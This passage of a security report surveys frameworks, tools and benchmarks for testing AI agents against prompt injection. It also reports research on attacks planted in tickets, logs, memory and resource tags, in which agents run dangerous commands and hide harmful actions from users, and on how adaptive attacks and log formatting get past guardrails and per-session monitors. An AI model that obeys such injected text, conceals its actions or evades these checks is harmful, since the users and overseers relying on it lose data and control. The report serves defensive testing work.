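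The threat list is also biased against some of the frameworks. The second-phase prompts asked the model to explain how each threat differed from those already known for single, stateless models, partly to avoid repeating what NIST's publications already address. Scoring NIST's documents against the remaining threats will therefore understate their coverage.

The total also depends on how the threats were divided into items. Injection has only 7 items, while non-determinism, data leakage and trust exploitation have 34 each. Perfect advice on injection would add less than 4 percentage points to a framework's coverage. On five items, no framework scored above 1, but three of those items concern planning methods that the retailer's assistant doesn't use, and another is a catch-all category called "Other Multi-Agent Trust Exploitation Risks".

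The study is still useful as a rough guide. OWASP's suite has the most direct advice on agents, and governance documents have almost none. The ranking of the frameworks in between is much less reliable, so a difference of a few percentage points isn't a good reason to choose one over another.

### LASM and the problem of shared labels

A framework may cover a threat without helping a team decide where to put a defence. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* proposes the Layered Attack Surface Model (LASM) to help with that decision. Its seven layers are the foundation model, planning and reasoning, memory, tool execution, coordination between agents, the ecosystem of outside components, and governance.

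Unlike MAESTRO, LASM has a second axis for the time between planting an attack and the harm:

- **T1, instantaneous:** the harm happens in the same pass through the model, as when a ticket makes the assistant request a harmful script straight away.
- **T2, within a session:** the injection stays in the context and takes effect a few steps later.
- **T3, across sessions:** the assistant saves the injection in its notes and acts on it in a later session.
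- **T4, not tied to sessions:** either the agent's behaviour drifts with no single malicious input, or somebody has trained a hidden trigger into the model.

T3 attacks are hard to catch because saving the note and reading it back both look like normal use of memory. The evidence is spread over two sessions, so a monitor that examines each session separately will miss the connection.

The survey tests whether this extra structure matters by checking whether attacks with the same OWASP label need different defences. Two of its cases fall under "insecure plugin design" in the OWASP list for LLM applications. In the first, the Postmark MCP server, an email tool for agents, secretly copied messages to an attacker. In the second, malicious content in a project's files led the coding assistant GitHub Copilot to run an attacker's code. LASM puts the Postmark case in the ecosystem layer, where the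 defence is to verify components against a signed inventory, and the Copilot case in tool execution, where the defence is to isolate what tools return. An inventory check would not have stopped the Copilot attack, because the malicious text was in a file and not in a component.

This criticism of the label is fair, but "insecure plugin design" comes from OWASP's 2023 edition, and the 2025 edition dropped it. The newer agentic list would probably put the two cases in separate categories, with Postmark under supply-chain vulnerabilities and Copilot under unexpected code execution. The test also covers only five attacks, and one author did the survey's coding, which no second person checked.

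The survey goes further and offers a proof that a defence in one layer cannot detect an attack in another. It considers a defence that reads only layer *i* and an attack that introduces its malicious content only in layer *j*. Because the layers have no data in common, the argument goes, the attack changes nothing that the defence can see, so

**Pr(defence detects or blocks the attack) = the baseline rate without the defence.**

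The survey's proof relies on a weak assumption, that malicious content introduced in one layer has no detectable effects in another. The ticket attack enters through a tool result, but it then produces a script, a request for credentials and a network connection. A defence without access to the ticket can still block any of these. The survey itself describes attacks that spread between layers, so the proof applies only to attacks that stay within one layer. Its advice to have some defence in every layer is still sensible.

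The survey also uses the grid to show where research is missing. It sorts 116 papers into 28 cells, one for each combination of layer and time class. Some papers belong in more than one cell, so there are 144 assignments in total. The slowest two classes in the top three layers (coordination, ecosystem and governance) make up 6 of the 28 cells (21%) but have only 9 of the 144 assignments (6.3%). Seven cells have no published defence, and researchers have documented attacks in three of those. None of the benchmarks in the survey tests T3 or T4 threats.

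The survey calls the neglected attacks the most severe, but counting papers doesn't show how severe an attack is. The counts also omit most industry work, including conference talks and red-team reports, because the search focused on academic papers.

### Cisco's criticism of top-ten lists

Chang and colleagues acknowledge that OWASP's lists turn scattered research into categories that security teams can test. But they argue that ten entries are too few for a comprehensive view, and that the lists barely address the stages of a system's life and are hard to turn into specific controls.

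Cisco's alternative framework has 19 attacker objectives, 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques, along with separate lists of MCP threats, supply-chain threats and harmful content. The extra detail can help. For example, the agentic top ten has one entry for tool misuse, while Cisco's framework separates attacks that need different tests, such as altering a tool's parameters, tampering with the tool itself and registering a fake tool under a trusted name.

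Chang and colleagues, who designed Cisco's framework, compare it with MITRE ATLAS, NIST's taxonomy, OWASP and industry guidelines on seven dimensions. Only Cisco's framework gets a "yes" on all seven. The comparison needs some care because Cisco sells security products and is promoting its own framework, and because the dimensions closely match the principles used to design it. One dimension is content safety, which covers outputs such as hate speech and bad medical advice, so OWASP's weak rating on it doesn't show whether the retailer's backups are safe.

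Chang and colleagues acknowledge that the first release of Cisco's taxonomy also doesn't fully map its objectives to controls, which they plan to add. A larger taxonomy is harder to keep consistent. Technique 1.3 is prompt injection across several agents in the main text but goal manipulation in the appendix, so two testers who report a finding under that number may mean different things.

### Five kinds of gap

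These criticisms and the retailer's example point to five things that a tester won't get from the main frameworks. For each one, defenders can reply that the framework wasn't designed to provide it. That is often true, but it is a less convincing reply from anyone who calls a framework comprehensive, as Chang and colleagues call theirs.

OWASP's lists name threats such as "tool misuse" but don't locate them in a particular system, because OWASP wrote them for thousands of companies with different systems. The retailer has to use its own diagram to work out whether to change the harness, the ticket server or the execution role. A layered scheme such as LASM narrows the search, but the engineers can't learn from it that somebody reused a role from an older project.

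**Paths across layers.** The ticket attack spans at least three entries in the agentic top ten, so teams that each handle one entry or one MAESTRO layer could miss it. Chang and colleagues recognise the same problem in their own taxonomy, which files each technique under one objective although attackers often use it as a step towards several. In fairness, a catalogue lists possible steps, and the route between them depends on the deployment. ATLAS helps more than most because its case studies follow attacks on real systems, though not on the system being evaluated.

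**Slow attacks through memory.** *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) argues that most current controls assume AI systems that are short-lived, narrow in scope or supervised by humans. Agents that keep memory don't fit the first assumption. Existing frameworks do include memory poisoning, which was the best-covered category in the sixteen-framework study. OWASP recommends checking what goes into memory, recording where it came from and keeping a way to undo it, but the frameworks lack a standard test for this threat.

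A test for memory poisoning needs at least two sessions, one to plant an entry in the agent's memory and another to see whether it does harm. An attack can succeed in the first session and fail in the second. Nguyen and colleagues cite an attack called MINJA that got its entries into memory in over 95% of attempts but achieved its final aim in 70%. OWASP can reasonably name a risk before anyone has built a benchmark for it, but a retailer that runs only single-session tests has no evidence about this risk.

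Guidance on agents and guidance on infrastructure tend to leave a gap around the execution role, the cloud role that sets what an agent's code can access. OWASP's agentic list notes that a compromised agent inherits access to databases and cloud services, and it recommends least privilege for each tool. But the retailer's scripts get their access from the role of the machine they run on, so even if an engineer restricted all three MCP servers, the scripts could still read the backups. Cisco's framework lists insufficient access controls but doesn't tie them to a cloud role.

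The US Department of Defense's 2025 guide to AI cybersecurity risk has the opposite weakness. Nguyen and colleagues find it strongest on infrastructure, including access controls and the impersonation of service accounts. But it relies on administrators to set access policy explicitly, and it has no controls for prompt injection through web content. People who write agent frameworks can fairly say that cloud providers already publish advice on permissions. The retailer needs someone to read both the frameworks and that advice, and work out what a manipulated script could do with the role it has.

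**Missing pass criteria.** NIST's Generative AI Profile calls for red-teaming, and Chang and colleagues want standard evaluation suites. Neither document gives the retailer a number of attempts to make or a success rate that would count as acceptable. Suppose a tester sends the assistant a malicious ticket ten times and it never obeys. If the true success rate is 5% and the attempts are independent, this result is more likely than not:

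**(1 − 0.05)¹⁰ ≈ 0.60**

OWASP covers test methods in a separate AI Testing Guide. NIST's framework is voluntary and leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to accept. A shop and a hospital shouldn't have the same threshold. But the retailer should decide before testing starts how many attempts to make and what result would stop the release. If it sets its threshold after seeing the results, it will be tempted to choose one that the assistant has already met.

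## Which test method suits which layer?

It is useful to send a malicious ticket many times, but checking the version number once is enough to identify server software with a known vulnerability. An agent has both kinds of weakness, so testers need more than one method.

In *Securing the AI Agent*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) build an open-source toolkit, AI-Infra-Guard, around this idea. They work at Zhuque Lab, a security group at the Chinese technology company Tencent.

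### Four kinds of evidence

Yang and colleagues start from what it would take to prove that a flaw exists. They distinguish four classes of evidence:

- **Signature evidence** is a known pattern that a tester can see from outside, such as a vulnerable version number or a configuration file that anyone can download.
- **Semantic evidence** comes from working out what code or text means. A misleading tool description need not match any fixed pattern, so a person or a model has to read it.
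- **Behavioural evidence** appears only when the system runs, as when an agent reveals its instructions after several turns of conversation.
- **Statistical evidence** comes from many attempts, such as the share of harmful requests that a model agrees to.

They then assign each class to a layer and a method. Their layers differ from the three used so far.

| Layer in AI-Infra-Guard | Evidence | Method | A question it could answer for the retailer |
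|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | Signature | Fixed rules | Does any AI software on the servers have a known flaw? |
| Protocol and tools | Semantic | A language model reads code and tool descriptions | Does the ticket server do what its description claims? |
| Agent behaviour | Behavioural | Another agent attacks through conversation | Can a user talk the assistant into misusing a tool? |
| Model | Statistical | Many attack prompts, with a model judging the replies | How often does the provider's model agree to harmful requests? |

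The principle is to use the least resource-intensive method that can produce the necessary evidence. For example, a language model could look up version numbers, but it would be slower than a scripted lookup and its answers might vary between runs.

In practice, the methods do not match the layers one to one. A single successful attack on an agent shows that the attack can work but not how often, so testers need statistical evidence there too. The scanner also covers only part of the infrastructure. It probes services over the network, so it could not detect that the retailer's execution role can read the backups.

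### The four modules

The infrastructure module sends web requests to a range of addresses and uses 107 rules to recognise 75 AI components, such as model servers. It then applies 1,443 vulnerability rules and sorts its findings by confidence. A finding is "verified" if the scanner has, for example, fetched an exposed configuration file and checked its contents. It is "version-based" if the component's version falls in a range with a known flaw, and "inferred" if the scanner has identified only which component is running.

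Yang and colleagues claim near-zero false positives for the patterns in their rules. But when the scanner can't read a component's version, it applies the rules anyway, which is reasonable for a first pass but will cause false alarms. It can also miss flaws, because it treats the label "latest" as newer than any numbered version. An old installation that still reports that label will look fully patched.

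The MCP module has two modes. If it has the source code, a language model studies the project, looks for flaws and then reviews its own findings. The model works from ten written descriptions of flaws, which also list cases it should not report, because models tend to report too much. If the module has only a live server, it reads the tool descriptions, calls the tools with test inputs and judges the replies. It counts a database attack as a finding only if the reply contains the database's contents.

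The code under review may contain a prompt injection, perhaps one telling the auditor to report nothing. The module instructs its model to treat everything it reads as data, but the model might not follow that instruction. The module also prevents the model from opening files outside the project, and this restriction holds even if the model follows the injection.

The module that tests running agents converses with the target. It finds out what the agent can do, then tries to make it leak data, misuse tools, follow planted instructions or exceed the user's authority. It begins with mild requests, escalates only if the agent refuses, and stops looking for a type of flaw once it has confirmed one example. This saves money, since every message to a hosted agent has a cost, but it doesn't produce a success rate. Where possible, the module checks the reply for a unique marker. If the marker exists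 only on a test page, the agent must have fetched that page.

This module simulates outside documents by pasting them into the chat. In the retailer's case, the malicious text would arrive through the engineer's chat window and bypass any filter on the ticket server. OWASP's *AI security testing* recommends sending test attacks along the route that untrusted data takes.

The jailbreak module uses sixteen datasets with about 7,250 prompts. It disguises them with encodings, role play or gradual escalation, and a second model judges whether the target complied. Most of the prompts ask for harmful content, so the retailer would learn little about its backups from the results. Prompt injection benchmarks are more relevant to that problem.

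### Tencent's detection results

Yang and colleagues report detection results for only one part of the toolkit, a scanner for agent skills. A skill is a package of instructions and code that a user installs to extend an agent. The scanner reads a skill without running it and checks whether the skill's behavior matches its stated purpose.

The researchers tested the scanner with nine models on their own benchmark, SkillTrustBench, which contains 5,520 cases selected from 62,652 marketplace skills. Three of the nine results show the trade-off between missed threats and false alarms.

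| Model inside the scanner | Overall rank | Harmful skills caught | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | 99.7% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 3 | 96.4% | 1.2% |
| GPT 5.5 | 9 | 99.0% | 18.7% |

The published rates for all nine models match, to the last digit, rates that could come from a set of 390 harmful and 166 harmless skills. The leaderboard therefore probably uses 556 cases, not all 5,520, and about 70% of them are harmful.

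A real marketplace should have a much lower share of harmful skills. Suppose 100 skills in 10,000 are harmful. The top-ranked version would catch nearly all 100, but it would also flag about 656 harmless skills, so roughly seven in eight alarms would be false. The version with Gemini 3.5 Flash would catch about 96 and raise about 119 false alarms. A team that has to investigate every alarm might well prefer the Gemini version, although it ranks third.

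The same lab built the scanner and the benchmark. Yang and colleagues say that an outside project, ClawScan, recommends the benchmark, but they cite no independent measurement of the scanner's accuracy. The dataset is public, so others could repeat the test. For the four main modules, Yang and colleagues count the rules, prompts and techniques the toolkit uses, but these counts don't measure how much it finds.

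### Checking agent code before it runs

Static analysis examines software without running it. *AGENT AUDIT* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) presents a static analyser from the University of Southern California for agents written in Python and for the configuration files that connect agents to MCP servers. The tool uses fixed rules and scanned 22,009 lines of code in 0.87 seconds, so a developer could run it after every change. Its rules can do some of the work that Tencent's scheme gives to a language model.

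For Python code, Agent Audit works roughly like this:

1. It marks values that a user or a model might control, such as the arguments of a tool.
2. It follows those values through the function.
3. It lowers its confidence if the code checks or cleans them.
4. It reports a problem if they can reach a dangerous operation, such as running code or querying a database.

A finding inside a tool function starts with a confidence of 0.90, compared with 0.55 in ordinary code, because the model supplies the tool's inputs. Other scanners in the package look for exposed passwords and keys, excessive privileges, and MCP settings that grant too much file access.

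Zhang and colleagues built a test set of 22 samples with 42 known vulnerabilities, some of them copies of published flaws in LangChain. Agent Audit found 40 and raised six false alarms:

**Recall = 40 / 42 ≈ 95%**

**Precision = 40 / (40 + 6) ≈ 87%**

Two general-purpose analysers, Semgrep and Bandit, found 10 and 11 vulnerabilities, with no false alarms. Bandit's reported 11 found and 26 missed add up to only 37 of the 42 vulnerabilities. Counting all 42 would lower its recall from the reported 29.7% to about 26%, which hardly changes the comparison.

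All six of Agent Audit's false alarms came from its MCP checks. It found all ten MCP configuration flaws in the test set, so 6 of its 16 alarms in this category (37.5%) were false, a higher share than the average suggests. The comparison also favours Agent Audit because neither rival interprets MCP settings and the same team wrote both the rules and the test set.

Agent Audit tracks data only within a single function. If the retailer's harness reads a ticket in one function and passes its text to another that runs a script, the tool can't trace the text between them. It also doesn't try any injections, so it can't show whether the model would follow instructions in the ticket. The execution role's permissions are normally set in the cloud account, outside the files Agent Audit reads.

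### Judging the sequence of actions

When testing a running agent, many testers record only whether the attack achieved its aim. Zhu and Yang (2026), in *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems*, argue that they should record the trajectory, the sequence of what the agent saw and did. Even if an attack fails at the last step, the agent may already have taken most of the steps towards causing harm.

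To measure this, Zhu and Yang write down a reference path of tool calls that would achieve the attacker's aim. If the path has *K* calls and the agent makes the first *M* of them in order, possibly with other calls in between, then

**progress = M / K**

They use this score to train a model that writes injections, favouring wording that gets the agent further along the path. They tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates office, travel and banking tasks. On average, 41.8% of its attacks succeeded, against 34.9% for the best automatic alternative. The agent under attack ran on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, so these rates shouldn't be applied to agents built on the strongest models.

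The difference between progress and success matters for test design. In the workspace tasks, the agent made the first call on the harmful path in 51.6% of cases, but the attack succeeded in only 16.9%. When Zhu and Yang switched the target to another small model, Gemma-3-12B, average success fell from 41.8% to 29.3%, while average progress fell only from 46.6% to 45.2%. Gemma may simply be worse at completing the harmful task, but a tester who looked only at success would conclude that it resists injections much better.

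The progress score can mislead too. In one example, the user asks the agent to find the Slack channel with the fewest messages, while the attacker wants it to collect the messages from every channel and post them to a website. One injection failed but scored 0.83 because the agent completed five of the six steps. Those five steps were listing and reading the channels, which the agent might have done for the user anyway. Running the same task without an injection would show how much of the score comes from ordinary work.

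An agent can also cause the harm without following the reference path. On the travel tasks, one rival method succeeded in 19.0% of attacks, but its average progress was only 11.9%. Some of the successful attacks must have left the path, because a complete path scores 1 and average progress would otherwise be at least 19.0%.

For the retailer, the tester would have to see which storage area the script opened, not just the names of the tool calls. A script needs the role's credentials to read the logs, so a request for credentials is not suspicious by itself. If the script opened the backups but failed to send them because somebody had closed the network connection, a test of the final outcome would report no breach. The trajectory would show that the role still needs fixing.

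### OWASP's test catalogue

The OWASP AI Testing Guide offers a broader list of things to test. OWASP's repository for the guide contains 32 tests in four groups.

| Group | Tests | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Application | 14 | Direct and indirect prompt injection, leaks of sensitive data, limits on agent behaviour |
| Model | 7 | Inputs that cause wrong answers, poisoned training data, goal alignment |
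| Infrastructure | 6 | Supply-chain tampering, exhaustion of resources, plugins that exceed their boundaries |
| Data | 5 | Exposure of training data, theft of data while the system runs, consent |

The guide, which OWASP classes as an incubator project, has no separate group for orchestration, so a tester would have to collect the relevant tests from the application and infrastructure groups. Cloud identities don't appear in the titles of the six infrastructure tests, although a tester could reasonably examine the execution role under "capability misuse". The guide also covers privacy and responsible AI, with tests for bias and toxic output.

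*AI security testing*, which OWASP publishes separately, fits agents better. It divides a penetration test into tests of the model's reasoning, tool execution, infrastructure and messages between agents. It has testers send forged tool calls directly to the access checks, bypassing the model. A forged call will get through if the only check is a sentence in the model's instructions.

OWASP also recommends separate tests for single messages and long conversations, because an agent that refuses a request at first may comply by the tenth turn. It asks testers to report whatever they did not test as a finding, so that a customer doesn't mistake a gap in testing for a clean result.

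### What white-box and black-box tests miss

A white-box tester can see the code, configuration and design diagrams, while a black-box tester has only the access of an outsider or ordinary user. Separately, a test is static or dynamic depending on whether the system is running. Zhu and Yang, for example, run the agent but also see its tool calls and know the harmful path in advance.

A white-box tester who reads the retailer's role permissions will find the access to the backups without sending a ticket. The tester can also see that the approval rule covers restarts but not scripts. But diagrams go out of date, and the code doesn't show how often the model will obey a stranger. White-box testers may also spend days on a flaw that no attacker can reach. Even they can't inspect some parts, including the outside provider's model and any MCP server whose supplier won't share its code.

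A black-box tester attacks the deployed system, including any mistakes missing from the diagram, and a stolen test record is strong evidence of a vulnerability. A failed attack is much harder to interpret. If ten malicious tickets do nothing, the model may have ignored them, a filter may have removed them, or the assistant may never have opened them. The tester also learns nothing about the role, because no script ran. The retailer could pass this test and still become vulnerable when the provider changes the model.

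Code review and live testing work best together. The tester uses the code and the permissions to choose the likely attack paths, then tries them on a running copy with full logs to see where each attempt stops. This won't show how long an outsider would need to find the same paths, which a black-box test can at least suggest. But a real attacker may have months to study the assistant, while a hired tester has perhaps two weeks, so a retailer that can pay for only one kind of test should probably let the tester see the code.

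## How is resistance to prompt injection measured?

Reading an agent's code and permissions shows what it could reach if manipulated. To learn how often manipulation would succeed, testers have to attack the running agent many times. They use benchmarks, which are shared sets of test cases, and competitions that pay people to find new attacks. The measured attack success rate against the same defence can range from about 1% to over 95%, depending on who chooses the attacks.

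### The parts of a test

A test of indirect injection needs a legitimate task, an attacker's objective, a place where hostile text enters and a way to check the outcome. In the retailer's case, an engineer might ask why payments are failing while a planted ticket contains instructions to send the fake customer record out of the sandbox. The tester then checks whether the assistant found the fault and whether the record left. The first check is needed because an assistant that refuses to do anything would pass the second.

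Most later tests follow the design of Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*. They simulated an office workspace, a Slack team, a travel agency and a bank, and wrote 97 user tasks and 27 attacker objectives. Pairing every task with every objective in the same environment gives the number of security cases:

**(40 × 6) + (21 × 5) + (20 × 7) + (16 × 9) = 629**

In one banking case, the user asks the agent to pay a bill, but the data it reads contains planted instructions to send money to the attacker. Ordinary code then checks what changed in the simulated accounts. Debenedetti and colleagues chose not to use a language model as the judge because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge.

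They report three rates:

- **Benign utility** is the share of user tasks the agent completes when nobody attacks it.
- **Utility under attack** is the share of security cases in which the agent completes the user's task without harmful side effects.
- **Targeted attack success rate** is the share of security cases in which the attacker's objective is met.

As in Zhu and Yang's tests, an attack success rate can be low because the agent is incompetent or because attacks that partly worked count as failures. In the 2024 tests, more capable models were often easier to attack, because weaker ones failed at the attacker's task even after accepting it. One objective required the agent to book an expensive hotel and email the user's personal details to the attacker. No attack got the agent to do both, but it often did one.

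Researchers still use AgentDojo. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) tested 13 models on it, and Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, added automated attacks that exploit access to a model's internals. But its tasks are now too predictable to test some defences properly. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentDyn* that only 6 of the 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after seeing new data, so a defence can score well by fixing the plan in advance. AgentDojo's documents also rarely contain useful instructions, so a filter can delete every instruction it finds and rarely disrupt a task. The same filter would stop the retailer's assistant from following a repair guide.

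AgentDyn has 60 tasks and 560 security cases covering shopping, GitHub and daily life. Its tasks take 7.1 steps on average, compared with about 3.5 in AgentDojo. Each AgentDyn task requires the agent to follow a helpful instruction from outside content. Li and colleagues tested ten defences and found that almost all either let too many attacks through or blocked too much legitimate work. Two filters, ProtectAI and PIGuard, reduced the share of completed tasks to nearly zero.

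### A public competition

Gray Swan AI, which hosts red-teaming contests, ran a three-week competition on indirect prompt injection with a $40,000 prize pool, sponsored by the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) reports that the 464 participants made 271,588 distinct attempts against 13 models, and that 8,648 of the attempts succeeded. The 41 scenarios covered agents that call tools (18), write code (15) or operate a computer through its screen (8).

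Participants wrote text to fill one gap in a prepared conversation, such as the body of an email. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took a harmful action and then hid it from the user in its final reply. A program checked the action and a model judged the reply. The judge model didn't receive the attacker's text, which reduced the risk that the injection would manipulate its verdict.

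Some attacks succeeded against every model. They succeeded most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5%, and least often against Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.5%. The rates for the other two Claude models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, were 1.0% and 1.3%. Attacks succeeded 4.8% of the time against agents that call tools, 3.1% against computer-use agents and 2.5% against coding agents.

These rates depend on which attempts are counted. Participants could see the agent's reply before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging, and they submitted only 67,634 attempts. Successes make up 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of submissions. Dziemian and colleagues calculate each model's rate from all attempts.

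The concealment requirement also lowers the rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those attempts apparently passed the check on the reply as well:

**0.16 × 0.53 ≈ 0.085**

The retailer would lose its customer database whether or not the assistant mentioned the loss afterwards, so the 16% is closer to the figure the retailer needs.

Only 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, but participants found at least one working attack in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds. For all the models, successes kept rising roughly in line with attempts, so participants showed little sign of running out of ideas.

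Dziemian and colleagues tested whether attacks transfer between models by rerunning 2,679 successful attacks against all 13 models and two others. The attacks succeeded 53% of the time against Qwen3 VL 235B, 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5% against Claude Opus 4.5. The comparison somewhat favours Opus because the set includes the attacks that had originally succeeded against each model, and few of those had succeeded against Opus.

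The direction of transfer matters more. The 44 attacks in the set that had succeeded against Opus also worked on every other model, with success rates of 44% to 81%, but none of those that had succeeded against Qwen worked on Opus. A tester who develops attacks on a weak open model, perhaps to save money, may therefore find none that work on a stronger one, while an attacker who starts with the strongest model gets attacks that work on many others. One family of 63 nearly identical attacks, which presented the conversation as a simulation with its own control panel, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

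Dziemian and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound on vulnerability to a single message. Participants did have unusual advantages, since they could read the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, and the organisers asked providers to switch off their safety filters. But the rates exclude harmful actions that the agent revealed to the user, so they aren't an upper bound on harm. More skilled attackers might also have done better.

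### Attackers who adapt

AgentDojo warned in 2024 that a fixed list of attacks would be a poor test, because it is easy to build a defence against any particular attack. A filter might recognise the wording of the test cases but miss the same request when a real attacker rephrases it.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against adaptive attackers. The automated attacks proposed a text, scored the result and used the score to improve the next attempt. The researchers also held a contest with over 500 human participants. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although attack success rates in most of the original evaluations had been near zero.

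Two of the defences tested were spotlighting, which marks text with special delimiters so that the model can tell the user's instructions from outside content, and prompt sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the outside text. Success rates against them were as low as 1% with AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but above 95% for both with an adaptive search. Human participants also found 265 successful attacks on spotlighting and 178 on sandwiching.

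Nasr and colleagues assumed attackers with large computing budgets, gave some of them full access to the model and chose the attack they thought most likely to beat each defence. A defender might consider this unfair, but the researchers say they wanted to know whether a defence can be broken, not how much it would cost. That is a reasonable standard for a published claim of robustness, though a retailer also cares about the cost.

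*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests an attacker that needs far fewer resources. It isn't told which defence is in place and sees only how many times each injection succeeded. Over six rounds, a language model suggests why earlier attempts failed and writes a new injection. The table shows results for an agent running on GPT-4o-mini, an older and fairly small model.

| Defence | How it works | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds |
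|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | A classifier looks for injected instructions | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI | A classifier looks for injected instructions | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | A model cleans the text that tools return | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| DRIFT | The harness limits tool calls to a plan based on the user's request | 2.6% | 6.4% |

PIGuard looks best of the four defenses under the fixed attack but is second worst under the adaptive one. It also reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed by a quarter to a half on every model, because it removed harmless text the agent needed. DRIFT, which limits the agent's actions, protected better but lowered task completion by 18 percentage points on GPT-4o-mini. CaMeL, which tracks where data comes from and restricts where it can go, gave the best protection overall but reduced task completion the most on four of the five models.

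Results also depend on the model. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the adaptive attack raised PIGuard's failure rate only from 0.0% to 4.6%. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the fixed attack succeeded in 0.3% of cases without any defence, so almost any product would appear to work. A vendor's test result therefore means little without the attack's success rate on the same model with no defence.

### Hostile text in cloud logs

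None of these benchmarks covers a cloud-operations assistant like the retailer's. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) comes closest, testing debugging agents that read cloud logs and can run commands. An attacker can plant text in those logs without a cloud account, as with the retailer's error logs.

LogJack has 42 pieces of log content, of which 32 contain attacks and 10 are harmless controls. They fall into five categories:

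- application logs (17)
- error reports (8)
- output from automated software builds (8)
- logs from small on-demand programs (6)
- records of account activity (3)

Some of the attacks are obvious, while others resemble a routine repair step and cite a made-up company procedure. Shah stored the content in real AWS services but intercepted every command before it could run.

The experiment tested eight models under three kinds of standing instruction. The active version told the agent to investigate and fix problems, the passive version to report without fixing anything, and the encouraged version to carry out fixes directly. The experiment ran each attack five times on each model under each instruction, for a total of 160 attack runs per condition.

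The table separates cases where the model's first dangerous command exactly copied the attacker's from cases where it issued any dangerous command.

| Model | Copied the attacker's command (active) | Any dangerous command (active) | Copied the attacker's command (passive) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 0.0% |
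| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0.6% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 19.4% | 0.0% |

The stricter measure misses some real harm. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised that a command was suspicious, removed the part that would have sent data to the attacker and ran the rest, which would have changed a setting on a live system. Recognising an attack didn't always prevent harm in other models either. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged the injection in 128 of its 160 active runs but still issued a dangerous command in 25.

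The looser measure has to be compared with the harmless control runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 issued dangerous commands in 19.4% of attack runs and in none of its 50 control runs, so the hostile text probably affected it even though it never copied a command. Opus issued them in 15.6% of attack runs and 18% of control runs, so those rates are no evidence that the attacks influenced it. However, Opus also copied some of the attacker's commands exactly, which is evidence that they did. Llama issued dangerous commands in 44% of control runs, so it would be risky to use even without an attack.

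Six of the attacks tried to make the agent run the attacker's code. Under the active instruction, Llama and Gemini each complied in 29 of 30 runs and GPT-4o in 22. Encouragement raised GPT-4o's count to 28 but lowered Llama's to 19. Neither Claude model complied under any of the three instructions.

The passive instruction is an easy precaution, and it worked well for every model except Llama. But a model may still ignore it, and Shah wrote his attacks by hand and didn't adapt them to each model. Sonnet's zero is encouraging for the same reason as PIGuard's, and it could change in the same way.

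### Measuring guardrails

Cloud providers sell guardrails, filters that scan text for attacks before the model reads it. Shah ran the 32 attacks through several of them. Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield detected one, Google's Model Armor detected none, and ProtectAI's open-source classifier detected one but also flagged a harmless control.

All of them detected the same attacks when he removed the surrounding log text. A buyer who pastes a suspicious sentence into a guardrail's demonstration page could therefore get a good result even if the guardrail would miss that sentence in a log. The retailer should test its guardrail with complete tickets and log entries, in the form the assistant receives them.

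Shah writes that log formatting defeats the guardrails of all three major cloud providers, but his results support this for only two. He didn't score Amazon's guardrail on the logs because it doesn't inspect the results of tool calls. That is a serious gap for an agent that reads logs through tools, but it doesn't show that log formatting defeats the guardrail.

Guardrails can also raise false alarms, and LogJack's ten controls are too few to estimate how often this would happen at a retailer that processes thousands of entries a day. Scanning the commands the agent tries to run partly worked, because dangerous commands are easier to recognise than the text that prompts them.

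### Tickets, approvals and resource tags

*NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) covers network operations, in which agents read tickets, alerts, logs and chat messages. Its 130 scenarios include 40 ordinary tasks, 40 with blunt attacks, 40 with more plausible attacks, such as a fake manager's approval, and 10 in which a risky change has genuine approval. The researchers tested three small open models on a single decision, which tool to call.

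Without a defence, the models chose an unsafe action in 82.5% of attack runs on average. A warning in the model's instructions reduced this to 25.6%, spotlighting to 18.3% and a second check by the same model to 10.0%. With the warning, the rate was 3.75% for Llama 3.1 8B but 63.75% for Qwen2.5 7B, so a prompt that works well for one model may do little for another.

The ten approved changes are useful because they show whether a defense also blocks legitimate work. Banning the configuration tool reduced unsafe actions to 5%, but it also blocked every approved change. A gate that compared each request with a separate approval record allowed no unsafe actions in 240 attack runs and let all the approved changes through. Shayoni and colleagues assume that attackers can't alter that record, so the result shows that the gate works as designed, but the attack runs didn't test whether someone could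 forge an approval.

Hostile text can also hide in data that people don't usually think of as messages. Researchers at Orca Security, a cloud security company, put instructions in the tags of a virtual machine, short labels that companies use to record things like which team owns it. They then asked the AI assistant in Prowler, an open-source security tool, about the cloud account. The planted text changed the style of the assistant's answers and made it list its tools and run a harmless one.

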